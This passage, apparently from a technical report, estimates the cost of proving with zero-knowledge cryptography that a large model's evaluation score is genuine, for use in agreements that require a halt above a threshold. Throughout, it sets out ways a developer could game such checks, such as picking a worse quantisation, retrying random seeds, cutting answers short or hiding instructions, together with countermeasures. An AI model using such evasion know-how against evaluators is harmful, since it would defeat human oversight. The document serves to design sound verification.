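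| Qu and colleagues | GPT-2 | WikiText-2 | 29.3 | 29.5 |
| Qu and colleagues | GPT-2 | PTB | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| Qu and colleagues | GPT-2 | LAMBADA | 48.4 | 48.7 |

Perplexity rose by less than 1 per cent in every row. For DeepProve, Gailly and colleagues report a cosine similarity of at least 99.6 per cent on GPT-2 with 12-bit numbers, so the lists of numbers from the two versions point in nearly the same direction. This doesn't show how many answers change, because a tiny shift can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied. *ZKTorch* (2025) gives more relevant evidence, because it tested its converted models on actual tasks, such as summarising text and recognising speech, and they did about as well as the originals.

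Some of the newest provers use smaller numbers and lose more accuracy. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves models with about 30 billion parameters in a 31-bit field. Sums of 16-bit products would wrap around in that field, so Sable rounds the inputs of most matrix products to 8 bits. For the open model Qwen2.5-32B, perplexity rose by 8.3 per cent, and the integer version's first choice of next token differed from the original's at 13.7 per cent of positions. Solberg reports that FlashProve's first choice differed from the original model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another.

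If mismatches at Sable's rate were independent, the integer version and the ordinary model would give the same 20-token answer only about one time in 20. The developer therefore has to generate the test answers with the integer version, rather than generate them with the ordinary model and prove them later.

Converting a model to integers changes its scores less than its wording, because a differently worded answer can be just as correct. On two newer models, Solberg's integer versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. A score of 60 per cent would typically vary by about 1.6 points from one random set of 1,000 questions to another.

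The difference in score between a model and its integer version is enough to matter near a threshold. Suppose an agreement requires a halt at 60 per cent, and the original model would score 60.9 but the integer version scores 59.3. The proof for the integer version is valid and does not trigger a halt, although the developer still has the higher-scoring original.

The developer also has some control over the size of the shift. Solberg removed 53 per cent of one model's perplexity gap just by changing how the conversion divides precision between two parts of the attention step, without affecting the size or cost of the proof. A developer who wanted a low score could choose the worse setting, and the proof would still pass.

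An agreement could prescribe a conversion program and require a proof that the developer applied it to the trained weights. Solberg's program takes less than four minutes on one GPU, but it uses floating-point arithmetic, which is hard to prove. A simpler rule would lower the threshold by the largest shift seen on similar open models.

Some inputs have no valid integer calculation because they produce values outside the permitted range. In *NanoZK*, for example, attention scores have to lie between −8 and 8. When a value in Sable leaves its range, an honest prover has to stop. Anyone can check whether this happened if the weights are public, but if they are secret, the developer could falsely claim it happened on questions the model had answered correctly. If the agreement requires a halt after a high score, it should count every question without a proof as correct.

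### Proving floating-point arithmetic

Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs add up thousands of products in an order that depends on the software and on how many requests run together, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

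Thaler's fast protocol for proving matrix products needs exact sums. If the GPU rounds after each addition, the protocol's equation no longer holds, and a prover who wants to prove every rounding must account for each step separately. In the earlier example with 2,048 tokens and a width of 8,192, that means about 137 billion steps instead of 84 million.

*Range-Arithmetic* (2025) cites a 2022 paper on short proofs of floating-point computations and ZIP, a 2025 proof system for AI models that supports 64-bit floating-point numbers. Large models usually run with 16 bits or fewer, so a 64-bit proof would be more precise than the GPU's computation but wouldn't reproduce its rounding.

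In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a virtual machine with built-in shortcuts for the 16-bit and 32-bit number formats that GPUs use. They designed it for training runs, and it checks only random samples of the arithmetic. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and have not measured the cost of a proof.

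Their scheme also requires GPUs to give identical results every time. In tests on eight H100s, enforcing this added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent to the running time of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the integer approximation acceptable for inference. That seems right for a model that scores far from the threshold, but not for one within a point or two of it.

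### Experts, long texts and many chips

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The proof has to show that the highest-scoring experts processed the token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. A prover can name the eight and show that none of the other 120 scored higher than any of them. Solberg also fixes a rule for ties, so the prover can't choose between experts with equal scores.

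Sable took 84.7 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens for this mixture-of-experts model, compared with 121.8 seconds for Qwen3-32B, a model of similar total size without experts. That is only 30 per cent less time, although the mixture-of-experts model uses roughly a tenth as many weights per token. Solberg calculates that FlashProve takes between a sixth and an eleventh of Sable's time per token and active parameter on mixture-of-experts models. Expert routing is therefore an engineering problem that developers have largely solved.

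In Song's design, the prover never reads experts that the model didn't use. This helps with short requests but not much with an evaluation. If 4,096 tokens each use eight of 128 experts, the average expert handles 256 tokens, so few experts are likely to go unused.

Long texts are a bigger problem. FlashProve's speed is for texts of 1,024 tokens, while a frontier model may write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. According to noze, Attestable describes its 16,000-token limit as temporary. On one GPU, Sable needed 253 seconds for four texts of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for one text of 16,384 tokens, the same total length. The extra 145 seconds come from attention. If attention work grows with the square of the length and everything else grows in proportion to it, Sable would need almost four hours for a text of 131,072 tokens.

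Large models also run on many chips at once, which changes the order of additions. A floating-point proof therefore needs to reflect how the developer divided the model, but an integer proof doesn't, because integer sums are the same in any order. The hardest case is when several chips share each matrix product and then add up their results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that, for this step, existing settings that guarantee a fixed order reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89 per cent. They propose writing special software to avoid the loss.

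### Fixing the random choices

Models often pick tokens at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. To prove that a token was picked this way, the prover needs a random number that it could not choose. Suppose tokens A, B and C have weights 5, 3 and 2, which total 10. The sampler multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by 10 and rounds down. Results from 0 to 4 select A, 5 to 7 select B, and 8 or 9 select C. If the random number is 0.62, the result is 6, so the model must output B.

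In Sable, the verifier supplies a random string. The prover hashes it together with the commitment to the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings to get a seed that determines all the random numbers. For an evaluation, the verifier should send its string only after the developer has committed to the weights. Otherwise the developer could keep making tiny changes to a weight, each giving a new seed, until the model happened to answer badly.

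Solberg points out that a developer could also refuse to answer until it receives a string it likes. If the developer wants a low score, counting unproved questions as correct removes the benefit of refusing.

The proof must also show that the answer is complete. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the developer has cut short as if it were complete. A developer could therefore cut off each answer just before the conclusion. Sable's proof shows that the model either wrote a stop token or reached the agreed maximum length.

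The verifier also has to know the whole input, including any instructions the developer adds before the question. A hidden instruction to answer incorrectly would lower the score, but the proof would still be valid.

These checks add little work. If the model always picks the most probable token, Sable compares that token with all 152,064 entries in Qwen2.5's vocabulary. These comparisons equal less than 0.5% of the roughly 43 million lookups per token that Sable needs for a 16,384-token text.

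### Tools and agents

In an agent test, the model works on a task in many steps and can use other programs, such as a code runner or a web browser. The model writes a command, the program returns text, and the model continues from there. The proof checks the tokens the model wrote and accepts the programs' replies as given. If the software running the test keeps the full record, a single pass over the final transcript covers all the model's steps. On long tasks, however, the software may have to shorten or summarise the record, and each shortened version needs its own pass.

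The outputs of programs the model uses during an evaluation need separate evidence. A zero-knowledge virtual machine can prove what a deterministic program returned. The developer would have to commit to the program and its starting files, then prove every instruction it ran. This is an engineering problem, but a large one when the task involves a whole server or a network of computers.

Even in principle, no calculation can show what a live website sent on a particular day. The site could sign its pages, or the evaluator could replace the live web with a stored copy and publish the copy's hash before the test. The evaluator could also run all the tools on its own machines and sign their replies, but it would then see everything the model did.

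### Grading the answers

Grading a multiple-choice answer takes one comparison with the answer key, which is almost no work next to proving the model's answer. Unit tests run code on sample inputs and check the results against the expected ones, which requires a virtual machine if the code is secret.

Many evaluations use a second language model as a judge to grade longer written answers. Anyone can repeat the grading if the answers are public and the judge is an open model. If the answers are secret, the developer has to run the judge and prove its inference too, including its instructions and random choices. The judge reads the question, the answer and a marking guide, so it processes more text than the tested model. A judge of the same size as the tested model would therefore at least double the computation needed for proving.

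The judge might also be another company's secret model. The developer would then have the answers and the other company would have the judge's weights, but an ordinary zero-knowledge proof needs one prover who knows all the hidden values. An open judge would be much simpler.

### What stays secret

South and colleagues describe three ways to package the proofs. The developer can publish all the outputs, prove only the score, or combine the outputs into one and add a proof that all the individual proofs pass. Publishing all the outputs takes little space for a small model; the package for a test on handwritten digits is less than 100 MB. Proving only the score requires somebody to write and audit a new scoring program for each type of test. The third option still makes the outputs public and the extra proof can be large, so it is mainly useful on blockchains.

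Proving only the score also requires proving that the individual proofs pass, and only part of that cost has been measured. Checking one of Sable's 4,096-token proofs takes about 4.2 million hash steps, and Solberg can prove the constraints for each step in 2.8 microseconds. That would add about 12 seconds to a proof that took 92.5 seconds, but the rest of the system for proving these checks doesn't exist yet.

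Sable also shows why the proofs themselves must hide the weights, as FlashProve's do. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and each proof reveals a small random part of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model. A large evaluation with a separate proof for each question could therefore reveal the whole model.

For tests with hidden prompts, South and colleagues suggest publishing a hash of the test and separate proofs of facts about the questions. The hash lets outsiders confirm that two models were given the same test. But the developer still sees the prompts and could train its next model to fail them, so a new model needs new questions whatever proof system is used.

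South and colleagues think future systems could also hide some details of the architecture, such as the number of layers, by making the proofs larger. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the full description private and give the verifier only its hash. That protects trade secrets but stops inspectors from looking for the kind of hash calculation that made the 2025 attack on proof systems possible.

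### A coding question, step by step

Suppose a cyber-security test asks a model to write a program that recovers a password from a badly encrypted file. The question has 300 tokens, the answer has 400, and ten unit tests decide whether the program works. The developer wants to keep the program secret. It would have to prove the following:

1. The weights match the commitment and lie in the permitted range. The range needs only one proof per model.
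2. The input tokens represent the agreed question and instructions, with nothing added. If the verifier can see the question, it can check this itself.
3. The model's calculations are correct at 699 positions. The last answer token doesn't need a position because the model never reads it.
4. Each of the 400 answer tokens follows from the model's probabilities and the agreed seed.
5. The answer ends with a stop token or at the maximum length, and no stop token comes earlier.
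6. The program submitted for testing is the one in the answer. A fixed rule has to turn the tokens back into text and separate the code from any explanation.
7. The program produces the claimed output on each of the ten tests. The proof has to cover the programming language's interpreter as well as the program. It also needs a limit on the number of instructions, because a proof can't measure how many seconds a program ran.
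8. All ten outputs match the expected ones, so the answer earns a point.
9. The point is included in the total score, along with the results of every other question.

Sable covers the model's work in steps 3 to 5 but does not hide the weights. For coding problems, South and colleagues concluded that proving a score without revealing the code would be much harder than publishing the proofs with the code. If inspectors may see the code, they can run the unit tests and add up the score themselves, and the developer has to prove only the first five steps.

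## Estimating the cost of proving a complete evaluation

None of the provers described so far has covered a whole evaluation of a large model, so any price for one has to come from smaller measurements. The simplest estimate assumes that proving time grows in proportion to the number of tokens and the size of the model:

GPU-hours = (N ÷ r) × (P ÷ P₀) ÷ 3,600 + C

- N is the number of tokens in the whole evaluation. It includes the prompts, anything that tools return to the model, and the text that a judge model reads and writes if there is one.
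- r is the number of tokens per second that a prover handled on one GPU in a test.
- P₀ is the number of parameters in the model used for that test, and P is the number in the model under evaluation.
- C is the one-time work of committing to the weights, in GPU-hours.

At a proving speed of 2.55 tokens per second, a 5-million-token evaluation of a model with 13 billion parameters would take 545 GPU-hours to prove. The same evaluation of a model with 405 billion parameters would take 31 times as long, or about 17,000 GPU-hours.

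### Sizes, speeds and prices

Most frontier developers don't publish the size of their models, but large open models can be used as substitutes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the sizes of several open models. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model that has about a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. The first estimate below uses P = 405 billion for Llama and P = 32 billion for Kimi K2.

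The slower proving speed is 2.55 tokens per second, which Sun and colleagues reached with a 13-billion-parameter model on an A100. The faster is 53 tokens per second, which noze reports for Attestable with a 31-billion-parameter model on an H100. Outsiders can't check Attestable's figure, but FlashProve's public code runs at a similar speed. Solberg's Sable also reached about 34 tokens per second with a 32-billion-parameter model, although it does not hide the weights.

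DeepProve would be a poor starting point. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that DeepProve's tests used the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, so an estimate for Llama 3.1 405B would have to multiply the measured time by 1,500. They also reran DeepProve on 24 processor threads and got 57 tokens per minute, excluding the time spent running the integer model to produce the intermediate values. Including that time, a 512-token text took 1,615 seconds, or 19 tokens per minute. The same omission may be why DeepProve's abstract gives higher speeds than its documentation.

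Measured proving times are a safer basis for the estimate than the overhead ratios that Xia and colleagues also report, because some of the baselines behind those ratios can't be right for an evaluation. They found that proving one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 47.8 seconds, 249 times as long as running it. The layer must therefore have taken 0.19 seconds to run, but an A100 at half its peak speed would need about 0.006 seconds. For a fine-tuning step on a model of the same size, they give a proving time of 253 seconds and a ratio of about 11,100. The unproved step would then have taken 0.023 seconds, but the forward pass alone would take an A100 about 0.09 seconds at its peak speed.

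The dollar figures below assume $3 per GPU-hour, which is roughly consistent with the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the training at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for comparable runs. If each H100 sustained 400 trillion operations per second, the training took about 26 million GPU-hours, at $2.30 to $4.50 per GPU-hour. The figures use the same $3 rate for the A100, which probably overstates the cost because the A100 is an older chip.

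Committing to the weights adds little to the total cost, so the tables below leave it out. Liang and colleagues needed 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on an A100. At that speed, the commitment would take 14 to 16 GPU-hours (roughly $50) for Llama 3.1 405B and 34 to 39 GPU-hours (roughly $110) for Kimi K2. FlashProve reportedly committed to a model with 400 billion parameters in 39 minutes.

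### Three evaluations

The estimate covers three evaluations of very different lengths:

- 5,000 questions with short answers, at 1,000 tokens per question and answer (5 million tokens)
- 5,000 questions that the model reasons about at length, at 20,000 tokens each (100 million tokens)
- 2,000 attempts at agent tasks, at a million tokens each (2 billion tokens).

These lengths are round assumptions, not counts from particular tests. The cost is proportional to the number of questions, but doubling the length of each answer can more than double the cost, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones.

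| Evaluation | Model | GPU-hours, research speed | Cost | Time on 1,000 GPUs | GPU-hours, company speed | Cost | Time on 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | Llama 3.1 405B | 17,000 | $51,000 | 17 hours | 340 | $1,000 | 21 minutes |
| Short answers | Kimi K2 | 1,300 | $4,000 | 80 minutes | 27 | $80 | 2 minutes |
| Long reasoning | Llama 3.1 405B | 340,000 | $1 million | 14 days | 6,800 | $21,000 | 7 hours |
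| Long reasoning | Kimi K2 | 27,000 | $80,000 | 27 hours | 540 | $1,600 | 32 minutes |
| Agent tasks | Llama 3.1 405B | 6.8 million | $20 million | 283 days | 137,000 | $410,000 | 6 days |
| Agent tasks | Kimi K2 | 540,000 | $1.6 million | 22 days | 11,000 | $32,000 | 11 hours |

The choice of prover changes the Llama figures by a factor of about 50. Even so, proving short answers with the slower prover would cost less than a thousandth of the low estimate of the model's training cost. The figures for agent tasks are much less reliable, because the formula uses the same cost for every token, however long the text is.

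### Does proving time grow in proportion to model size?

In the measurements so far, proving time has grown more slowly, roughly with the square root of the model's size. If that pattern continued, the short-answer evaluation of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 3,000 GPU-hours at the research speed instead of 17,000. That estimate is probably too low for a model this large, because the work on its weight matrices would take most of the proving time.

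The proving speed reported in research may be too high. Xia and colleagues ran the public zkLLM code on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and calculated that all 32 layers would take about 25.5 minutes for 2,048 tokens. That is about two and a half times as long as the 620 seconds Sun and colleagues had reported for a model of that size. The rerun used a different version of the A100 and revised code, and Xia and colleagues don't regard it as an exact replication. Scaled in proportion to model size, their estimate gives 60,000 GPU-hours for the short answers, or $180,000.

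Proving this evaluation would therefore plausibly take between 3,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours at research speeds. A government or a large AI company could pay for even the upper end of that range.

Ordinary tuning is unlikely to bring zkLLM up to the company speed. Xia and colleagues made four changes to its code, such as keeping intermediate values on the GPU instead of writing them to disk. Some steps became faster and others slower, and the total time for one layer fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

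Speeding up one part of a proof often speeds up the whole proof much less. Xia and colleagues cite Chimera, a system that made the sum-check part about eight times faster but the complete proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, because the commitments then took most of the time. They suggest running the model in an integer format from the start, so that the GPU's ordinary matrix circuits produce the values the proof needs. Producing those values took 44 per cent of zkLLM's proving time at 2,048 tokens, so even removing this step would make the prover less than twice as fast, and a 50-fold gain would need a different design.

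### Active or total parameters?

The figures for Kimi K2 assume that the proof only has to cover the 32 billion parameters used for each token. If it had to cover all one trillion, the cost would be 31 times higher. Proving the short answers would then take 42,000 GPU-hours at the research speed, or $126,000, and 850 GPU-hours at the company speed.

The two provers with published results on mixture-of-experts models differ in how much they save from inactive parameters. Sable saved only 30 per cent on such a model, so total parameters predict its cost better than active parameters do. When only active parameters are counted, FlashProve proves slightly more of the model's arithmetic per second than Attestable's prover does on a dense model, so it seems to get almost the full saving.

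A developer with a mixture-of-experts model would want a prover designed for that architecture. Using a prover that wasn't would make the short-answer evaluation more expensive but still affordable.

### Attention over long texts

Attention changes the estimate far more than model size does, because a text 50 times as long has 2,500 times as many attention scores.

To price the scores separately, take the invented model from the theory section, with 100 layers of 64 heads, and suppose that every head looks at all the earlier text. Attestable's two speeds imply a rate of about 335 million scores per second. At that rate, one answer takes:

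- 10 seconds for 1,000 tokens (3.2 billion scores)
- 64 minutes for 20,000 tokens (1.28 trillion scores)
- 2,650 hours for a million tokens (3,200 trillion scores).

The attention work for a single agent attempt would thus take one GPU more than 15 weeks. At the rate implied by Liang and colleagues' softmax measurements, which is about 60 times lower, the same work would take 18 years.

The totals below add this work to the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. They count some attention work twice, because the measured speeds already include attention over shorter texts, but this has little effect on the totals for the agent tasks.

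| Evaluation | GPU-hours, research speed | Cost | Time on 1,000 GPUs | GPU-hours, company speed | Cost | Time on 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 18,000 | $53,000 | 18 hours | 360 | $1,100 | 21 minutes |
| Long reasoning | 660,000 | $2 million | 27 days | 12,000 | $36,000 | 12 hours |
| Agent tasks | 325 million | $975 million | 37 years | 5.4 million | $16 million | 227 days |

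The short answers cost almost the same as before, and the reasoning answers cost about twice as much. The agent tasks cost about 40 times as much at the company speed and 48 times as much at the research speed. A mixture-of-experts design would hardly reduce the cost, because almost all the work is now in the attention scores. Kimi K2's small number of active parameters saves less than 3 per cent of the total for agent tasks at the company speed.

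The agent tasks could cost less to prove with a model that restricts most of its attention to nearby tokens, as Gemma 4 31B does. Gemma has a twentieth as many heads with full attention as the invented model. With Gemma's layout, proving the attention scores would take about 265,000 GPU-hours at the company speed instead of 5.3 million, and the whole agent evaluation would cost about $1.2 million.

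The software that runs the tasks can also limit how much text the model sees at once. If it divides each attempt into ten separate texts of 100,000 tokens, the model computes a tenth as many attention scores. The model then has to work from summaries of what it did earlier, which may lower its evaluation score, so the parties should agree on the limit before the test.

### Memory for weights and intermediate values

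An estimate in GPU-hours is useful only if the proof fits on the machine. Xia and colleagues found that proving one fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter model needed more memory than a 40 GB A100 has, but took 327 seconds on an 80 GB A100. In the tests where they measured it, moving data between the GPU, main memory and disk took at most 8 per cent of the proving time. A prover that works through the model in pieces may therefore lose little speed if each piece fits on the GPU.

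Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights in about 100 layers, so one layer takes up 16 GB at 4 bytes per weight and 130 GB at 32 bytes. An 80 GB GPU could hold a whole layer if the proof used a small field, but with zkLLM's 256-bit field the prover would have to divide each layer further.

Main memory also matters when there are many GPUs. FlashProve needs about 290 GB of main memory with a single GPU for its 400-billion-parameter model. If that requirement grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would need about 725 GB. A server with eight GPUs would then need 5.8 TB, unless the GPUs shared one copy of the weights.

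For long answers, the intermediate values are the bigger problem. In the invented model, one layer's attention scores for a 20,000-token text take 51 GB at 4 bytes per score, or 410 GB at 32 bytes. For a million-token text, a single head in one layer produces 2 TB of scores even at 4 bytes. The prover commits to many of these values before it learns which random points the checks will use, so it must either store them or recalculate them later.

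With current software, memory can quickly become a problem as the text gets longer. When Xia and colleagues doubled the text from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, zkLLM's peak GPU memory for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 21.2 to 29.3 GB. At 20,000 tokens, that layer would need about 170 GB if memory grew linearly with length and about a terabyte if it grew quadratically. For a model more than a thousand times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, DeepProve used 60 GB of main memory for 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024.

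The mathematics allows a prover to work on a few heads or a block of rows at a time, rather than hold all these values at once. FlashProve already streams the weights this way. But somebody has to write software that does the same for very long texts, and show that the extra recalculation doesn't make proving too slow.

### What batching could save

Proving many answers together lets the prover share its work on the weights across them. Xia and colleagues measured this work separately in VeriLoRA, a prover for fine-tuning that uses the same kind of commitment as zkLLM. Opening the commitments to the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 11.5 seconds for any text length from 64 to 2,048 tokens. The time to open the commitments to intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds over the same range.

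The weight openings made up 30 per cent of the proving time at 64 tokens and less than 5 per cent at 2,048. Sharing them among thousands of answers would therefore save a useful amount of time on multiple-choice questions but very little on long answers.

DeepProve has a larger fixed overhead per proof. On a GPU, it took 270 seconds to prove 64 tokens and 1,278 seconds to prove 1,024, so the longer text took less than a third as much time per token. If proving time is a fixed overhead plus a constant time per token, the overhead is about 200 seconds. A developer who proved thousands of short answers one at a time would incur this overhead for each answer.

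The speeds in the tables come from texts of at least 2,000 tokens, where the fixed part is already small. Applying them to 1,000-token answers assumes that the prover can combine at least a few answers in one proof. Otherwise, the short-answer evaluation might cost up to about twice as much.

### Why expert judgements have been more pessimistic

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models, but it appeared in February, months before Attestable and FlashProve reported their speeds. It also addresses companies that secretly serve customers a cheaper model, and detecting this requires proofs during everyday use. Evaluations happen far less often, and their proofs can take days.

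The best-known estimates are about training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considered how a verifier could check that a training run followed agreed rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote Shavit's view that cryptographic proofs can't efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of parameters. Shavit proposed instead that the developer give the verifier a record of the training, which the verifier could test by repeating parts of the run. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and random variation in the hardware would make the results diverge from the original.

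*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a RAND working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews and had not yet been peer reviewed. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, it puts the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. The six layers of verification it recommends rely on security features in chips, devices attached to chips, and people such as whistleblowers and those interviewed by inspectors.

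An overhead of 500,000 times would rule out a proof of frontier training, because a training run that cost $100 million would cost $50 trillion to prove. A small evaluation would cost far less. Running Llama 3.1 405B on 5 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, while training it took nearly 10 million times as many. At 400 trillion operations per second, the evaluation takes less than three GPU-hours and costs about $8. At the same overhead, proving it would cost $4 million, which a government could pay if a treaty depended on the result.

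There are also good reasons to expect a lower overhead for an evaluation:

- The weights stay the same throughout an evaluation, so one commitment is enough. Training changes them at every step. At Liang and colleagues' speed, committing afresh after each of a million steps would take about 15 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, more than half as long as the training itself.
- Training also calculates how each weight should change and then updates it. The prover has to account for these calculations and all their intermediate results, none of which exist in an evaluation.
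- A developer can run the whole evaluation with an integer version of the model. A proof of training has to match what the GPUs actually did in floating-point arithmetic, because a run in integers would produce different weights.

The implied overhead for the short-answer evaluation is about 6,000 at the research speed and a little over 100 at the company speed, well below the estimate for training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues dispute that estimate too. Their plan would add only 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, but that figure excludes the cost of the proofs.

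According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues also object that such proofs reveal information about the model's architecture. This objection does apply to evaluations, and faster hardware won't solve the problem there either.

### Which evaluations are within reach?

**Proving an evaluation with short answers is affordable.** For a dense model with 405 billion parameters, it would cost $180,000 even at the speed of the slow zkLLM rerun, and about $1,000 at FlashProve's reported speed. Memory is not an obstacle either, because FlashProve has already handled a model of about this total size and texts of about this length. The remaining obstacle is the lack of software that covers every step of the test for the developer's own architecture.

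The older research code isn't ready either, and renting more GPUs wouldn't be enough to fix its problems. Xia and colleagues tested the version of zkLLM that they had tried to speed up and found that a proof still passed after they altered the weights. They also couldn't run a 7-billion-parameter model with DeepProve in any configuration they tried.

**For a dense model, proving an evaluation with long reasoning would cost $36,000 at company speeds and about $2 million at research speeds.** The higher figure is about 2 per cent of the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B, but the proof would take 27 days on 1,000 GPUs, which is a long time to wait for a decision about a halt. The main obstacles are memory and the software needed to manage it. Attestable's limit of 16,000 tokens is just below the length assumed here and, by noze's calculation, a sixteenth of the length Gemma 4 31B accepts.

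**Agent tasks are out of reach for now.** No prover discussed here has a published result for a text close to a million tokens long, and the proof would also need evidence of what the tools returned. With better software, money would become the main obstacle. Full attention over a million tokens would cost $16 million at the company speed and almost $1 billion at the research speed. Restricting most of the attention to nearby text would reduce the $16 million to roughly $1 million, so the model's design affects the cost here more than its size does.

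The wait could be shorter with more than 1,000 GPUs. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. A developer that has paused training until it can prove a score has a similar cluster sitting idle, and at the company speed that cluster could prove the agent tasks in about two weeks.

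## Proving only a sample or only a part

Even without a faster prover, a developer can reduce the computation needed to prove an evaluation by proving only some of the answers, or only some of the steps behind each answer. The verifier then catches a false result with a stated probability rather than near-certainty. That probability depends on how much the developer would have to falsify to change the outcome.

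### Committing first and sampling afterwards

If a developer knew in advance which answers it had to prove, it could produce those honestly and invent the rest, so it has to commit to every answer before anyone knows the sample. For 5,000 prompts, it can hash each answer, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one short string is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. After publishing the string, the developer can't change any of the answers, but it can reveal any one of them along with 13 hashes that link it to the string.

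The two sides then draw a random number that neither controls. For example, each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which answers the developer must prove.

Suppose a share f of the answers is false. A randomly chosen answer is true with probability 1 − f, and k chosen answers are all true with probability (1 − f)^k. The developer can't prove a false answer, so the chance of catching at least one is

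P = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 5 per cent of the answers are false, 59 proofs catch the developer with 95 per cent probability, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If 1 per cent are false, the same probability takes 299 proofs. The total number of answers hardly matters. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes this kind of audit for companies that serve AI models, notes that a few thousand proofs are enough even for a service with billions of requests a day.

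If the check on each answer is weaker, the auditor needs a larger sample. When the check detects only a share d of false answers, f·d replaces f in the formula. In the example from *IMMACULATE*, 10 per cent of the answers are false and the check detects 1 per cent of those, so the auditor needs about 3,000 checks. If only 1 per cent of the answers were false, the auditor would need about 30,000 checks, six times the number of answers in a 5,000-prompt evaluation.

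The random number that selects the sample must not come from a hash of the developer's own messages, because the developer could then keep retrying in private until the sample missed a false result. If each sample had a 5 per cent chance of missing it, this would take about 20 attempts on average.

Song uses the same order of steps within a single request. The prover commits to the reply, receives a challenge that selects parts of the calculation, and only then commits to the intermediate values in those parts. This avoids most of the work of committing to intermediate values. But the challenge comes from a hash, so the chance that a cheating prover escapes detection has to be far smaller than 5 per cent.

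### A result close to the threshold

The verifier can use the reported score to work out how many proofs it needs. Suppose an agreement requires a halt if the model answers at least 3,000 of 5,000 questions correctly (60 per cent), and the developer reports 2,950. If the true result is 3,000 or more, at least 50 of the committed answers must be false. The verifier can therefore choose a sample large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of 50 false answers.

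| Reported score | Fewest false answers that could hide a halt | Proofs needed for 95 per cent detection |
|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent | 250 | 59 |
| 58 per cent | 100 | 147 |
| 59 per cent | 50 | 290 |
| 59.8 per cent | 10 | 1,294 |
| 2,999 correct answers | 1 | 4,750 |

The third row lists 290 proofs instead of 299 because the sample never includes the same answer twice. The exact chance that a sample of k answers misses all b false answers among M is C(M − b, k)/C(M, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For small samples this is almost the same as (1 − f)^k, but the difference grows as the sample covers more of the test.

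Reporting a lower score doesn't help a dishonest developer avoid detection. The verifier needs fewer proofs, but the developer has to falsify more answers, so the chance of detection stays at 95 per cent or a little more. Two states that wanted a 99.9 per cent chance would need about 640 proofs for the case in the third row.

A single failed proof has to void the whole result. The earlier suggestion to count every question without a proof as correct is too lenient here, because a sample of 290 would contain about three of the 50 false answers, and adding three correct answers to 2,950 doesn't reach 3,000. Honest developers need some protection from the stricter rule, since a few of their answers may have no valid integer calculation. They could declare those answers before the sample is drawn and accept that each one counts as correct.

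The parties could also calculate the score from the proved sample alone. If the sample has k answers and a share p of them is correct, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/k). For 400 answers and a score of 50 per cent, that is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin is about 5 points in either direction, which is too wide to settle most results near a threshold.

The same 400 proofs establish the score much more precisely if the developer has committed to all 5,000 answers. The committed answers already give the score, so the sample only has to rule out widespread lying. If 36 of the answers were false, the 400 proofs would catch at least one with 95 per cent probability. If all 400 pass, the verifier can therefore be fairly confident that the reported score is within about 0.7 points of the true one.

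If the committed answers are secret, the developer also has to prove that their marks add up to the reported score, which is a small calculation on 5,000 ones and zeros. For each sampled answer, the developer also proves that the mark is right.

### Why the saving is smaller than it looks

Proving 59 requests instead of 5,000 reduces the number of proofs 85-fold, but the setup takes the same time either way. With FlashProve's 39-minute setup and roughly nine seconds per request, one GPU would take 13.6 hours for 5,000 requests and 48 minutes for 59, a saving of about 17-fold.

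The saving could be even smaller, because the requests in a small sample would probably share less of the work of loading the weights. At the 58.8 seconds that *Maverick* reports for a single request, the 59 proofs and the setup would take 97 minutes, and the developer would save a factor of about eight.

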